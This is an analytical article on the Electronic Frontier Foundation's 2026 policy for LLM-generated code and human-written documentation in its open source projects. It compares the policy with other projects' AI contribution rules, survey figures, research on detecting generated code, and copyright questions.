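# The Electronic Frontier Foundation's policy on LLM-generated code and human-written documentation

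## What EFF decided and which projects it covers

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a US nonprofit that defends civil liberties online and maintains free software. In February 2026 it announced an AI contribution policy, which sets out whether and how people may use generative AI in the changes they offer to its projects. The policy concerns large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and code and can produce either from a prompt. EFF accepts LLM-generated code but expects contributors to understand it and disclose that they used an LLM. It also wants people to write the explanations that accompany the code. EFF has since replaced the first version of the policy with a longer and stricter one. The wording of the blog post that announced the first version matches neither.

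EFF was founded in 1990 and lists its methods as impact litigation (lawsuits that a group brings in the hope of changing the law for everyone), policy analysis, grassroots activism and technology development. Its technologists build software to defend people against covert tracking and inconsistent encryption online (EFF, 2017). Millions of people rely on this software, and EFF uses its tools page to ask for donations and for volunteers with design, programming or security skills. That page links to "Coding with EFF", a page for volunteers that contains the policy.

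### How an outside change gets into a project

EFF releases its software under free and open source licences, so anyone may copy and alter it. To propose a change to the official version, a contributor copies the project's files, edits the copy and saves the edits as one or more "commits", each a bundle of changes with a short description. The contributor then opens a "pull request", which submits the commits to the project's maintainers, the people who decide what goes into the project and keep it working. The maintainers review the proposed change and accept or refuse it. EFF's projects do this on GitHub, a site that hosts code.

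Automated tests usually run on a pull request before anyone reviews it. For Certbot, one of EFF's programs, it is generally enough to open the pull request and let GitHub run the integration tests, which check that the parts of the program work together, according to Certbot's *Developer Guide*. Someone then has to read the change, which can be demanding. The contribution guide for Boulder, a server program that EFF also lists among its projects, requires tests for new features and bug fixes. Under the guide's rules, GitHub blocks a change until a designated "code owner" other than the author has approved it. Two trusted contributors should normally approve it as well, though the project may waive this second condition for a change that affects only documentation or only tests. Reviewers can ask questions or request corrections, and the contributor revises and resubmits until a maintainer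 merges the change or closes the request. Each round takes up a maintainer's time, whether or not the project benefits.

Most pull requests contain explanation as well as code, and EFF's policy treats the two differently. Suppose a contributor alters a program that renews website certificates so that it starts earlier. The change might look like this:

```
# Start early: this leaves time to retry if the first attempt fails.
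if days_left <= 30: renew()
```

The first line is a code comment, a note in the source file for human readers. The computer ignores it. Documentation is text that explains software to its users or developers, such as a manual, a reference page or an introductory README file. Here it might be a sentence in the manual: "The program renews each certificate 30 days before it expires." The pull request description is the text a contributor attaches to say what the change does and why. It could read: "Renewal used to start on the last day, so a single network fault could let the certificate lapse. This starts it a month ahead. I tested it on two servers." An LLM can write the code and all three kinds of text from one prompt.

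### The four points and the announcement

The first version of the policy had four points. EFF asked contributors to "refrain from submissions that you haven't thoroughly understood, reviewed, and tested", a line quoted in *EFF policy says bots can code but humans must write the docs*, the aggregator Briefly's excerpt of a press article. EFF also asked them to disclose when they had used an LLM. The other two points were "Descriptions and comments should be made by you" and "Project leads can determine if submissions aren't reasonably reviewable."

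Samantha Baldwin and Alexis Hancock of EFF announced these rules on 19 February 2026 in *EFF's policy on LLM assisted contributions to our open source projects*. Baldwin is a policy and research technologist with a background in software development, electrical engineering and linguistics, according to EFF's staff list. The post's date sometimes appears as 20 February because it went up at 00:42 Universal Time, when it was still the afternoon of the 19th in California. The policy is slightly older than the post, which opens by describing it as "recently introduced".

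Most of the announcement is about the burden on reviewers. EFF wrote that LLMs produce code that looks human-made but can contain underlying bugs, and that small teams find this code exhausting to review. If the contributor does not understand the submission, the maintainer may have to rewrite it. EFF declined to ban the tools because it considered a ban impractical to enforce and contrary to its general ethos. It still objected to them on privacy, censorship, ethical and climate grounds, and complained that technology companies were again asking the public to trust them.

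On explanatory text, the post goes further than the rule it announced. EFF wrote that "we now explicitly require" contributors to understand their code, and "that comments and documentation be authored by a human". The coding page used only "should", and it covered descriptions and comments, while the post covers comments and documentation. They also differ slightly on who must write the text. A comment written by the contributor's colleague would satisfy the post's "a human" but not, on a literal reading, the page's "you".

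The press based its coverage on the post. Ground News' *EFF policy says bots can code but humans must write the docs* lists three headlines, one of which says that EFF will accept generated code but "demands" human documentation. Another writer in the listing compared the policy with one published within 24 hours of it by MicroPython, a version of the Python language for small devices, whose maintainers had begun to require AI disclosure on every pull request. The writer said that neither policy is a ban and both require transparency. This slightly overstated EFF's policy, since its page at the time asked for disclosure but did not require it.

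The most noticed outside reaction came from Amanda Brock, chief executive of OpenUK, which represents Britain's open technology sector. In the article that Briefly excerpts, she said that people in open source were just beginning to understand what AI-generated code does to projects and to those who maintain them. Her remark was about the general problem, not EFF's response to it. Automated summaries of the coverage are a poor guide to the rules. In the one attached to the Briefly excerpt, contributors "must" disclose and test LLM-assisted work, but EFF only asks them to.

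### The stricter text that replaced it

EFF did later impose those obligations. At some point between the announcement and December 2026, it rewrote the policy on the coding page, under the heading "Policy Regarding AI-Assisted Contributions". EFF says it is still "open to accepting AI-generated code", but it now gives a different main reason for caution. In February it was worried about buggy code and tired reviewers. EFF now says that its staff review outside work partly to help other people gain experience, and that a person who uses AI to write the code, submit the pull request and answer the reviewers gains none. It therefore gives generated code lower priority than code that people wrote. It adds that if it only wanted generated code, it could use its own resources and avoid reviewing what outsiders had prompted.

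Four things now push a submission down the queue:

- it falls outside the team's projected work plan;
- the contributor has sent several pull requests in a short period;
- the contributor has ignored the project's checklists;
- it is too large for one person to review in a reasonable time, which EFF puts at roughly 400 lines of code.

The page describes these submissions as "deprioritized", which is weaker than refused, although the difference may be slight for a small team with a long queue.

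Seven guidelines follow, and nearly all of them use "must". Contributors must explicitly disclose that a contribution is AI-generated or AI-assisted. They must understand, review and test it themselves, and they must write the commit descriptions and comments. The other four guidelines cover parts of the process that the February text did not address. Contributors must handle later modifications personally and may not answer a reviewer's feedback with generated text. EFF asks for human replies to its staff's questions because "we took the time to have a human craft a response to you". Contributors must fill out issues, the bug reports and requests in a project's public tracker, without generating them automatically. Anyone who requests a feature must be able to explain what they are asking for.

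Contributors may not file ordinary bug reports written by a machine, but EFF makes an exception for security reports. It accepts a fully auto-generated vulnerability report if a person has reviewed, tested and confirmed it before submission, and if it follows the project's own vulnerability policy. EFF does not explain the exception. A plausible reason is that a real vulnerability is worth knowing about even if the report is badly or mechanically written.

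The table sets the three texts beside each other on the points where they overlap.

| Subject | Coding page, February 2026 | EFF's announcement | EFF's current coding page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | "Please refrain" from work not understood, reviewed and tested | EFF "explicitly" requires understanding | Contributor must understand, review and test |
| Disclosure | A request, opening with "Please" | Encouraged, as a help to maintainers | "You must explicitly disclose" |
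| Human-written text | "Descriptions and comments should be made by you" | Comments and documentation "authored by a human" | Commit descriptions and comments "must be written by you" |
| Limits on review | Project leads may judge a submission not reasonably reviewable | A concern about unreviewable code, with no separate rule | Lower priority on four grounds, including size |

The requirement that people write the documentation, which gave the press its headline, appears only in the blog post. It was not among the four points, and when EFF rewrote the coding page and made almost every other rule stricter, it kept the phrase "descriptions and comments" without adding "documentation." EFF has not withdrawn the sentence from the blog post. Perhaps its staff think documentation is obviously included, or perhaps the post was loosely worded from the start. A contributor who reads only the coding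 page, which is where EFF sends volunteers, would find a clear rule about comments but would have to guess whether it also covers a manual page.

### The projects on the list

The coding page also lists the software EFF wants help with. In February it listed Certbot, Privacy Badger, Boulder and Rayhunter. The current page adds apkeep.

EFF develops Certbot, which obtains and renews the certificates that websites need for encrypted connections, normally from Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority. For new developers, Certbot's contributing file recommends EFF's code of conduct and the parts of the developer guide on finding issues, coding style and submitting a pull request, but not the AI policy.

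Privacy Badger, also EFF's own, is a browser extension that blocks companies from tracking people across websites. In February 2026, its contributor guide also opened with a request to follow EFF's code of conduct, then listed where to go for bug reports, security problems and translations. Rayhunter, a newer EFF project, runs on an inexpensive mobile hotspot and looks for signs of cell-site simulators, devices that imitate a phone mast to locate or intercept nearby phones. The last of the five, apkeep, is a small command-line tool for downloading Android apps, which is useful to researchers who want to inspect them.

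EFF runs these four projects, and its central policy applies whether or not a project's own files repeat it. Someone who arrives through GitHub could still miss it. For example, a newcomer to Certbot who reads only what the contributing file recommends will learn the rules on code formatting and conduct, but may never see the one on LLMs.

It is unclear whether the policy covers Boulder, the server software behind Let's Encrypt. The Internet Security Research Group, a separate nonprofit that EFF helped to establish, runs both. EFF's page lists Boulder among the projects "we are currently working on", directly below the policy, which makes no exception for it. Read literally, the policy would cover Boulder. But a 2024 copy of the page already listed Boulder, long before the AI rules existed, so the listing shows only that nobody removed it when EFF added the rules. EFF says its code of conduct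 covers all official EFF public projects, their official communication channels and the public repositories under EFF's own GitHub account. The AI policy has no such scope clause, and Boulder's code is under the Let's Encrypt account.

Control over merging matters more than either list. Under Boulder's guide, Boulder's own code owners and trusted contributors approve changes. The patch requirements in a 2025 version of the guide cover tests, safe deployment and permission for maintainers to edit, but not AI. EFF can tell the volunteers it sends to Boulder how it would like them to behave, but it has no evident way to make Boulder's maintainers refuse an LLM-written comment, so the policy probably does not bind those maintainers.

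### EFF's own staff

The rules are written for outside contributors. In the announcement, EFF referred to code that contributors "submit to us". On the current page, it contrasts "external sources" with its "internal resources" and assumes that staff could generate code themselves if they chose to. That sentence is conditional, so it isn't evidence that staff do use LLMs for this work. The page doesn't forbid EFF engineers from generating code, or require them to disclose it or write the comments by hand.

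EFF does have an internal rule for images. Supporters had been asking whether its blog images and shop items came from AI generators, and D'Andrade (2026) answered on 11 August, in *Who (or What) Generates Images for EFF?*, that people make all of them, "with very rare exceptions". The small design team made that decision itself, partly because its designers draw on years of consultation with EFF's lawyers, technologists and activists. D'Andrade does not extend the rule to code. EFF's designers avoid AI generators almost entirely, whereas outside programmers may use them to write code but must explain the code without them.

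### The argument among Rayhunter's developers

Rayhunter's developers had their own discussion of the problem in GitHub thread 867, *Reducing Vibe Coded Slop PRs*. "Vibe coding" means prompting an LLM for software without reading the output closely, and "slop" is maintainers' name for low-quality AI output submitted with little care. "PR" means pull request.

The person who opened the thread proposed adding instruction files for coding agents to Rayhunter. A coding agent is a system built on an LLM that edits files, runs programs and can submit changes with little human help, and many contributors now use one. Some agents look for an instruction file when they start work in a project. Anthropic's Claude reads one called CLAUDE.md, and GitHub's Copilot has an equivalent. On first use, the agent would read Rayhunter's contributing guide, ask the user a few questions about what they planned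 to contribute, and stress the importance of testing and of checking that anyone wanted the feature. It would then leave a marker file on the user's machine so that it did not repeat these steps. The files would also contain notes on building the program and on the layout of the code, so the agent would not have to scan all of it. The proposer expected better pull requests and better-informed contributors.

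A participant who uses Claude objected that the files would interfere with their own setup. They preferred to update the contributing guide and already had a draft. The proposer then suggested a lighter version, a CLAUDE.md that only pointed to the guide, and said people with their own instructions could move them to a separate local file. The participant rejected the whole approach, arguing that users should be responsible for reading the guide and that if Claude produced nonsense, the maintainers would "just close the PR", since the fault was the user's. The proposer conceded the point but still worried about the time maintainers lose looking at bad pull requests before closing them.

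That exchange is a disagreement about where to put effort. Instruction files might catch some bad submissions before anyone has to read them, but they meddle with other people's tools. EFF's policy instead relies on a rule about responsibility, which doesn't interfere with anyone's setup but takes effect only after a maintainer has opened the pull request and found the nonsense.

Later in the thread, a participant linked to issue 868, where they had posted the stance they thought the project should take, and summarised it as "ultimately you have to understand and review what you're submitting". For the time being, they expected to add another checkbox to the pull request form. They said entirely nonfunctional submissions were easy to spot and reject. They did not mind a rough first draft if it served as a proof of concept and the contributor could recognise its faults after review and clean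 it up without much pushing. Their problem was with contributors whose work did not improve under review. The thread ends with an offer to share a script that formats the code and runs the project's automatic checks on a contributor's own machine before they submit a pull request.

The thread probably predates EFF's policy, though the public copy has no dates or names. One participant was still looking for the right words for the contributing guide, and nobody mentioned an EFF-wide rule, which would have been the obvious thing to cite if one had existed. The thread's phrase about understanding and reviewing is very close to the policy's February wording, but this does not show that Baldwin or Hancock drew on the discussion.

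The proposal resembles EFF's later text even more closely. The proposer's complaint about features nobody had discussed corresponds to the ground about the team's work plan, and the checkbox corresponds to the ground about ignored checklists. The objection to authors who cannot improve their work under review corresponds to the guideline that contributors must understand and handle all further changes themselves. Maintainers of any busy project could have written the same list independently, so the match is weak evidence of influence, but it does suggest that the people who revised the policy were dealing with the same kind of pull request.

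## Allowing LLM code instead of banning it

Most open source projects with written rules on LLM-generated code accept it, as EFF does. The rules fall into four broad groups. Some projects ban all LLM output. Others, including EFF, accept generated code but want people to write the prose. A third group accepts both once a person has reviewed them, and a few projects encourage contributors to use AI.

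### The four positions in the projects' own words

The developers of the programming language Zig allow "No LLM-generated content, whether it be code or prose". NLnet Labs, a nonprofit that writes software for running the internet, accepts "No output of LLMs in code or documentation" and wants a human author for both. Those two bans cover what contributors submit, while the maintainers of yt-dlp, a video downloader, forbid using LLMs, agents and any other AI tools "for any kind of contribution". Under a literal reading, someone who asked a chatbot to explain an error and then wrote the fix by hand would break yt-dlp's rule but not Zig's. All three quotations are from Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, who collected them in August 2026.

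The closest match to EFF's rules is Bevy's *AI Policy*. Bevy is a free game engine, and its maintainers tolerate "careful human-driven AI use in some code-related areas". They refuse generated images, 3D models and sound, as well as generated public-facing prose, "including documentation, issues, PR descriptions, or release notes". As at EFF, contributors must disclose their use of AI, understand what they submit and talk to maintainers in their own words. Unlike EFF's coding page, Bevy's policy lists documentation among the text that people must write themselves, but it omits comments, which EFF includes. Bevy also lets people translate their messages with AI if they include the original text, an exception that EFF's page doesn't make.

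web-platform-tests' *Policy for LLM (AI) Use* is a milder version of the same idea. This project maintains shared tests for web browsers. It lets contributors use LLMs to help write commits, but generated text in descriptions and discussions must carry a label and sit in a collapsible block outside the main text.

LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, takes the third position. Its *AI Tool Use Policy* lets contributors use "whatever tools they would like" as long as a person reads and reviews all generated code and text before asking anyone else to. LLVM's maintainers strongly recommend, but don't require, that people write their own pull request descriptions. As an example of approved use, they describe a contributor who generates documentation, then checks and edits it before submitting it, which EFF's announcement rules out.

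Other projects have borrowed LLVM's text, including webpack, which bundles JavaScript files, and PROJ, a library that converts map coordinates. PROJ's *AI/LLM tool policy* keeps the example about documentation but opens with a warning that the document covers only how people should behave when they submit LLM code. The PROJ community has not decided whether such code is acceptable at all, so PROJ holds the third position provisionally.

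The maintainers of Vector, a program for collecting logs and measurements, write, "We use AI tools ourselves and encourage their use." The developers of PicoClaw say that they built much of it with AI and designed their contribution process around that. Both projects still set conditions for contributors. PicoClaw's must say how much of a change AI wrote, and Vector's must "Keep conversations human". EFF is warier of AI than Vector is, but its rule on conversation is nearly the same.

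### How common each position is

Hora and colleagues provide the best figures so far. They started with the 2,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars, which are users' bookmarks, leaving out copies of other projects and any with fewer than 100 commits or no commit in 2026. They searched for AI rules in dedicated policy files, contribution guides and the instruction files that coding agents read. After removing false matches by hand, they had 245 repositories. They then added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as Zig, LLVM and the Linux kernel, for a total of 281.

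Each of the three authors classified a third of the policies. As a check, two of them independently classified the same 30 policies on six subjects and agreed on 162 of the 180 labels, or 90%. The results on three of those subjects were:

| AI use | Code contributions | Communication | Issues, bugs and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged | 20 (7.1%) | 2 (0.7%) | 3 (1.1%) |
| Permitted | 214 (76.2%) | 39 (13.9%) | 44 (15.7%) |
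| Forbidden | 42 (14.9%) | 78 (27.8%) | 41 (14.6%) |
| Not addressed | 5 (1.8%) | 162 (57.7%) | 193 (68.7%) |

83.3% of the policies permit or encourage AI-generated code, so EFF's choice to allow it is typical. Most policies don't address AI in communication, but of the 119 that do, 78 (about two thirds) forbid it. EFF's combination of rules is not rare either. At least 31 of those 78 policies must accept AI in code, because only 47 policies overall forbid generated code or don't address it.

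These figures do not show how many projects want people to write the documentation. Hora and colleagues use "communication" to mean comments, discussions, code reviews and feedback. They count documentation as a code contribution, along with code, pull requests and commits. A project that accepts generated code but not generated documentation therefore gets one label for both, and the 83.3% may include many or few such projects.

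The percentages also cover only the repositories where the search found AI rules, which were 245 of the 2,000, or about 12%. Some of the others may have rules elsewhere. EFF's policy, for example, is on its website, and Certbot's contributing file doesn't refer to it, so a search of project files would probably miss it.

Hora and colleagues see no early sign that projects are becoming more restrictive. They compare their 83.3% with the 78% in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), an earlier study of 118 policies. The comparison is weak because the later sample is larger and includes the 36 additions, and because the categories changed. The earlier study put 22% of policies in a class that "discourage" AI, including that of the social network Mastodon, which said only that its maintainers "generally do not encourage" such contributions. The later study counts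 policies that forbid AI, and this stricter definition could explain some of the apparent shift towards permission.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, sorted projects by their reasons. They looked for AI rules in the 800 most-starred repositories, found 37 projects that had them and followed links from those to 30 more. They read the texts as they stood in February 2026, the month of EFF's announcement. They did not set out to measure how common each view is, and a sample built by following links could not do so. Of the 67 projects:

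- 14 treat generated material as a risk that review cannot remove, and prohibit it;
- 40 admit it under special conditions, such as disclosure and personal responsibility;
- 13 apply their ordinary quality standards and write few rules specific to AI.

EFF belongs with the 40. Of these, 43% also exclude some particular kind of generated material, as EFF does with generated replies to reviewers. EFF could also have avoided a ban by taking the approach of the group of 13. The maintainers of Oh My Zsh, an add-on for the command line, write that they are "not interested in policing tooling", only in accountability. EFF's February request that people understand, review and test their work would suit such a project, since it makes sense for any code. Its present practice of giving generated code lower priority would not, because it puts code at a disadvantage for being generated.

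Maintainers who allow AI tools are often also irritated by how contributors use them. Hora and Robbes class FastAPI, a Python framework for web services, as welcoming AI because its maintainers encourage contributors to use any tools they want. Yet Yang and colleagues report that the same maintainers liken careless AI submissions to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a server with more requests than it can handle.

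### Can a project enforce a ban?

EFF gave two reasons for not banning LLMs, and the first was that people use them so widely that a blanket ban would be impractical to enforce. The argument needs three premises, of which EFF stated only the first:

1. LLM use is widespread among the people who write code.
2. Maintainers cannot identify generated code reliably enough to keep it out.
3. A project should not adopt a ban that it cannot enforce.

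The first is true, at least if "widespread" refers to projects. Hora and colleagues cite estimates that in early 2026 close to 30% of projects on GitHub, and 76% of new ones, used coding agents. The share of individual changes looks much smaller. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) found an agent's signature on about 6% of recent commits in 1,226 established projects that had each received at least one pull request from an agent. This is a minimum, because users can switch the signatures off. Any search that relies on a single kind of trace will undercount, according to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories.

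The second premise has strong support. Horikawa and colleagues used signatures to identify the agents' work among 7.8 million commits, then deleted the signatures and trained detectors to recognise that work without them. On projects not used in training, the best detector scored a random agent commit higher than a random human commit about 86% of the time.

This is much less useful to a maintainer than it sounds, because human commits so outnumber agent commits that even a modest error rate produces many false alarms. In a batch of 1,000 commits, 59 of them by agents, the detector would flag about 88. It would be right about 29 of those and wrong about the other 59, and would miss 30 agent commits. Some of the apparent false alarms may be generated code that nobody signed, so the detector could be better than these figures suggest, but the data cannot show by how much.

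Most of the signal came from the commit messages and the size of the changes, and little came from the code itself. Claude Code's typical message had 73 words, against 10 for people in the same projects. When the same kind of detector had only the changed lines of code, about 15% of the commits it flagged were an agent's. When Claude Code's commits were also compared with human ones of similar size, the detector did barely better than chance. A general-purpose model from OpenAI, gpt-6-sol, did about as well as the simpler detectors on a smaller sample that included the messages.

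This is especially awkward for EFF because contributors who follow its rules write their own commit descriptions, which removes the best clue that a machine wrote the code.

*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) reports a better result for whole pull requests. Its system distinguished agents' pull requests from people's with a score of 0.89, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. But the test data was balanced between the two kinds, so the system didn't have to find rare cases, which hurt the other detectors. Ghaleb also found that nearly all of the useful evidence came from descriptions and commit messages, and that code added very little.

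False accusations are another problem. In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on Python, Java and C++, then tested them on a mixture that included unfamiliar languages and kinds of program. Every trained detector scored below random guessing. Some pieces of human code were also classified as machine-generated by every model, although the researchers could find nothing machine-like in them.

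A maintainer can face the same uncertainty with a single submission. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to a media player that added 8,770 lines across 95 files. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said AI had only autocompleted code. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, though it's impossible to tell from the commits who was right.

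Detectors do much better with prose. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared general models with commercial detectors on 36,427 documents, including essays, news articles, fiction and peer reviews. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. The commercial detector Pangram also caught 97% and flagged none of the human texts. One author works for Pangram's maker, but the study does little to promote the product, since it shows general models matching it at a lower price.

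Results were worse for mixed text. When a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or polished the words, the leading models recognised the prose as AI-written about four times in five. The documents averaged 751 words, far longer than a typical code comment, and the researchers did not specifically test software documentation.

People can still hide generated prose. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a model rewrite the abstracts of 642 academic papers. When the model worked from the original abstracts, an older version of Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results, depending on the period the papers came from, and its competitor GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. After the researchers ran the texts through a "humanizer", a program that disguises generated writing, each detector flagged fewer than 4%. A contributor who had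 an LLM tidy up an honest explanation could therefore look more suspicious than someone who disguised a wholly generated one.

Experienced readers may detect LLM-generated text as well as software does. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), the majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only 1 of 300 articles. A maintainer who works with LLMs every day might well recognise a generated manual page, but probably not a one-line comment.

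So EFF's claim about enforcement holds for code but is much weaker for prose. This difference also matters for whether EFF can enforce its documentation rule.

### Whether an unenforceable ban is still worth having

Bevy's maintainers voted for a full ban because of concerns about quality, ethics and legal risk, but found they couldn't apply it fairly. A new contributor who disclosed AI use and submitted bad code was easy to deal with. When reviewers couldn't tell whether code was generated, they had to either accuse the contributor on weak evidence or take their word for it. The maintainers found this exhausting, and it didn't save them time. They concluded that "what we were punishing was disclosure, not use", since contributors who didn't disclose AI use risked little. This is one project's account and includes no count of cases, though the maintainers had wanted the ban to work.

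Rust's developers reject the idea that a rule needs to be enforceable. In August 2026 they adopted a policy for the language's main repository that tightly restricts generated code and requires people to disclose LLM text in public posts unless the policy exempts it. Jynn Nelson, who wrote the original draft, concedes in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026) that parts of the policy are unenforceable, and writes that "This is not a bug". The policy is meant to draw a clear line so that moderators can judge what people did without first guessing their intentions. Reviewers may close a pull request that breaks the policy, "no questions asked". Nelson tells them that "Style is not evidence" and that they do not have to work out whether code is generated.

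The same reasoning could support a ban. Honest contributors would obey it, and maintainers could cite a published rule to quickly refuse those who admitted using an LLM. But nobody has shown how many people a ban deters. Hora and colleagues leave the question of whether contributors follow AI policies at all to future research.

The difficulty of enforcing a ban cannot alone justify EFF's decision to allow LLM-generated code, because most of its existing guidelines are also hard to enforce. EFF has no direct way of knowing whether someone tested a change, wrote a comment unaided or disclosed every use of an LLM.

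Bevy's experience suggests an argument against a ban that EFF did not make and that is stronger than the one it published. EFF wants contributors to disclose LLM use so that it can decide how to spend its time, and a ban would give them a reason to lie. A reviewer's questions may also expose a contributor who does not understand the code, but someone who understands it fully and generated it in breach of a ban may never be found out.

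EFF also did not say that it wanted LLM-generated code. Linebender, a group that develops graphics software, gives that reason for not banning it. Linebender says that maintainers tend to dislike LLM submissions, but that agents can produce high-quality code. On its current page, EFF comes close to the opposite view, saying it could generate code itself if that were all it needed.

### The objection to banning a tool

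EFF's second reason was that "Banning a tool is against our general ethos". EFF also called itself a strong advocate of using tools to innovate. This argument depends on two disputable assumptions: that an LLM is a tool like any other, and that refusing work made with a tool amounts to banning it.

Some developers accept LLM-generated code without hesitation. Hora and Robbes quote the policy of ClickHouse, a database, which calls AI "a normal developer's tool, similar to an IDE, an OS, or a keyboard". (An IDE is a program for writing code.) *Free Software and LLM Contribution Policies*, from sicpers.info, argues from the principle that everyone should be free to use, study, share and improve software. It concludes that restricting how people use their own computers to work on a project is "perverse", and compares such a rule to refusing any patch edited with vim, a text editor.

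The comparison with vim is not very convincing. A reviewer has no reason to care which text editor a contributor used, because the editor doesn't determine the content of the code. But LLM-generated code may contain design choices that the contributor never noticed. An LLM can also produce far more code than the maintainers have time to read, and its use raises questions about who owns the code.

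The other assumption is weaker still, because a project that refuses generated patches does not stop anyone from using an LLM on their own copy of the program. The licence guarantees that freedom but does not oblige maintainers to merge the result. EFF's own conduct fits this narrower reading, since it tells contributors not to answer its staff with generated text, and its designers make nearly all of its images without AI. Its ethos is at most a presumption against bans, which a good enough reason can overcome.

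Software Freedom Conservancy, another organisation with similar values, leaves the choice to each project. It is a US nonprofit that supports free and open source software (FOSS) projects and takes action when companies break free software licences. Its *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* explicitly supports project leaders who refuse all LLM contributions. It asks them not to shun people who submit generated code, and to refuse it as gently as they would a newcomer's first patch that falls short technically.

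The Conservancy detests proprietary software, including the most popular LLM systems, but it calls their use an "appropriate strategic compromise" when they can massively speed up improvements to free software. It notes that free software developers have used proprietary tools for nearly fifty years. EFF and the Conservancy both accept that people will use these systems, but only EFF argues that a ban would be out of character for its movement. This argument explains why EFF allows LLM code but gives other projects little reason to do the same.

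### Complaints that do not count against a contribution

EFF's announcement is much more hostile to AI companies than its rule on code would suggest. EFF says the privacy, censorship, ethical and climate concerns about LLMs are largely a continuation of technology companies' older harmful practices, and accuses the companies of "speedrunning their profits over people".

EFF's post does not explain each concern, though most are familiar from wider debates. A developer who uses a commercial LLM usually sends prompts and code to a company's servers, which is a privacy risk. The company decides which requests the model will refuse, which gives it some control over what people can read and write. Training and running large models takes a lot of electricity, and companies have trained them on other people's work without asking. Much of this concerns the power of the few companies that own the systems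 a growing number of programmers depend on.

EFF does not treat any of these concerns as grounds for refusing a pull request. Contributors do not have to use a model that runs on their own computer or avoid any particular company. EFF asks only that they know how to use the tools "safely". Its current coding page does not mention these concerns.

There is a case for keeping the harms of AI tools out of code review. A maintainer can judge whether a patch works, but not how much electricity went into it, and rejecting one volunteer's bug fix would not change how an AI company behaves. EFF can press the companies through lawsuits and campaigns. On the other hand, an organisation that accepts LLM-generated code makes the tools a little more normal, and someone who thinks their harms are severe enough will not be reassured that the code passed its tests. Rust's policy records that many in its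 community consider any use unacceptable for this reason, while many others find value in AI.

Nelson and Bevy both describe a compromise in which nobody in either project has to review AI-assisted work, so people who object to LLMs can stay without handling the output. The Conservancy's first recommendation is to support people who reject these systems. EFF's page doesn't give its reviewers this choice, though EFF may have an informal arrangement with its staff.

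### Copyright and licences

EFF mentions copyright in its announcement only to say that extending it would be "an impractical solution to the problem of AI generated content". By this it means giving copyright owners more control over AI training, for instance by requiring developers to buy a licence for every work they use. EFF has argued that training is often fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission. It has also argued that requiring licences would favour the largest companies, which can afford them, over researchers and small competitors, and that much of the money would go to publishers and record labels instead of artists.

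That argument is about what the law should be, but a software project has to deal with current law. Under current law, the generated code might have no owner, or somebody else might own part of it.

The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that copyright protects AI output only where a person determined enough of its expressive content. Writing a prompt is not enough by itself with the systems now generally available, but a person can hold copyright in their changes to the output or in a creative arrangement of it. In March 2025 a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. The owner of the image in that case had named a machine as its only author, so the court did not have to decide how much human input is enough.

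This matters to free software because its licences rest on copyright. One that EFF uses, the GNU General Public License, is "copyleft", meaning that anyone who distributes a modified version must offer it on the same terms. If nobody owns a generated function, the licence cannot impose that condition on someone who copies only that function. The loss from one small patch in a large program is slight, but it would grow with the share of unedited LLM code.

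The second uncertainty explains most bans on licensing grounds. A model can reproduce passages from its training data without the contributor knowing. Many projects ask contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their code, and some maintainers think nobody can honestly certify this for LLM output.

Yang and colleagues quote the policies that two such projects had in force in February 2026. The maintainers of QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, called the legal status of generated content "ill-defined" and said they would decline contributions they believed to contain it. The developers of the operating system NetBSD presumed LLM code to be "tainted" and barred it without prior written approval from the core team. QEMU's maintainers can reject a contribution because they believe it contains generated content, without proof. This partly answers EFF's point about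 enforcement, but it also invites the accusations that troubled Bevy.

Other projects make contributors responsible for copyright. LLVM requires contributors to have the right to submit their code and warns that "Using AI tools to regenerate copyrighted material does not remove the copyright". The project removes material that breaks this rule. The weakness is that contributors can't keep out copied code they don't recognise. But programmers can also copy code by hand without telling anyone, and projects have long relied on their promise that they have the right to submit it.

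Software Freedom Conservancy advises against hasty legal conclusions, including the popular one that LLMs remove the copyright from code and so ruin copyleft. It says that the tool's immediate input matters as well as its training data. A contributor usually asks an LLM to change an existing program, and if that program is under a copyleft licence, the change must be too. The Conservancy considers a copyleft licence the safest choice for generated work until the courts have settled more, partly because every widely used model was trained on a lot of copyleft code.

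In its policy, EFF does not ask contributors to check where generated code came from or to confirm that they may license it. Individual projects may cover this in their own terms, but the gap is still surprising for an organisation with so many copyright lawyers. EFF could close it with one sentence like LLVM's and still accept LLM code.

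## What makes a contribution reasonable to review

In February, EFF let project leads "determine if submissions aren't reasonably reviewable". It did not define the phrase, say what would happen to such submissions, or restrict the rule to LLM-generated code. The AI policy of ESLint, a program that checks JavaScript for mistakes, is narrower. It lets maintainers close a pull request without review if AI-generated content makes it difficult to review. EFF's wording let a lead turn away a confusing patch without first working out whether a person or an LLM wrote it.

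EFF has since replaced the clause with four grounds for giving a contribution low priority, but one of them, the limit of roughly 400 lines, is still based on what one person can review in a reasonable time.

A submission can be called reasonable to review if someone who knows the project can decide whether to accept it in the time the project can spare. That depends on the code, the contributor's explanation, and the available staff. A patch that is reviewable in March might not be in August, when the only developer who understands that part of the program is away.

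### How reviewability differs from correctness, size and usefulness

Suppose a contributor rewrites Certbot's whole renewal system in 6,000 lines, and every line is correct. EFF's maintainers would still have to check it, which could take a week. A maintainer could reasonably decline the rewrite without finding a fault in it. The contributor could make the same work reviewable by dividing it into twenty steps that each leave the program working.

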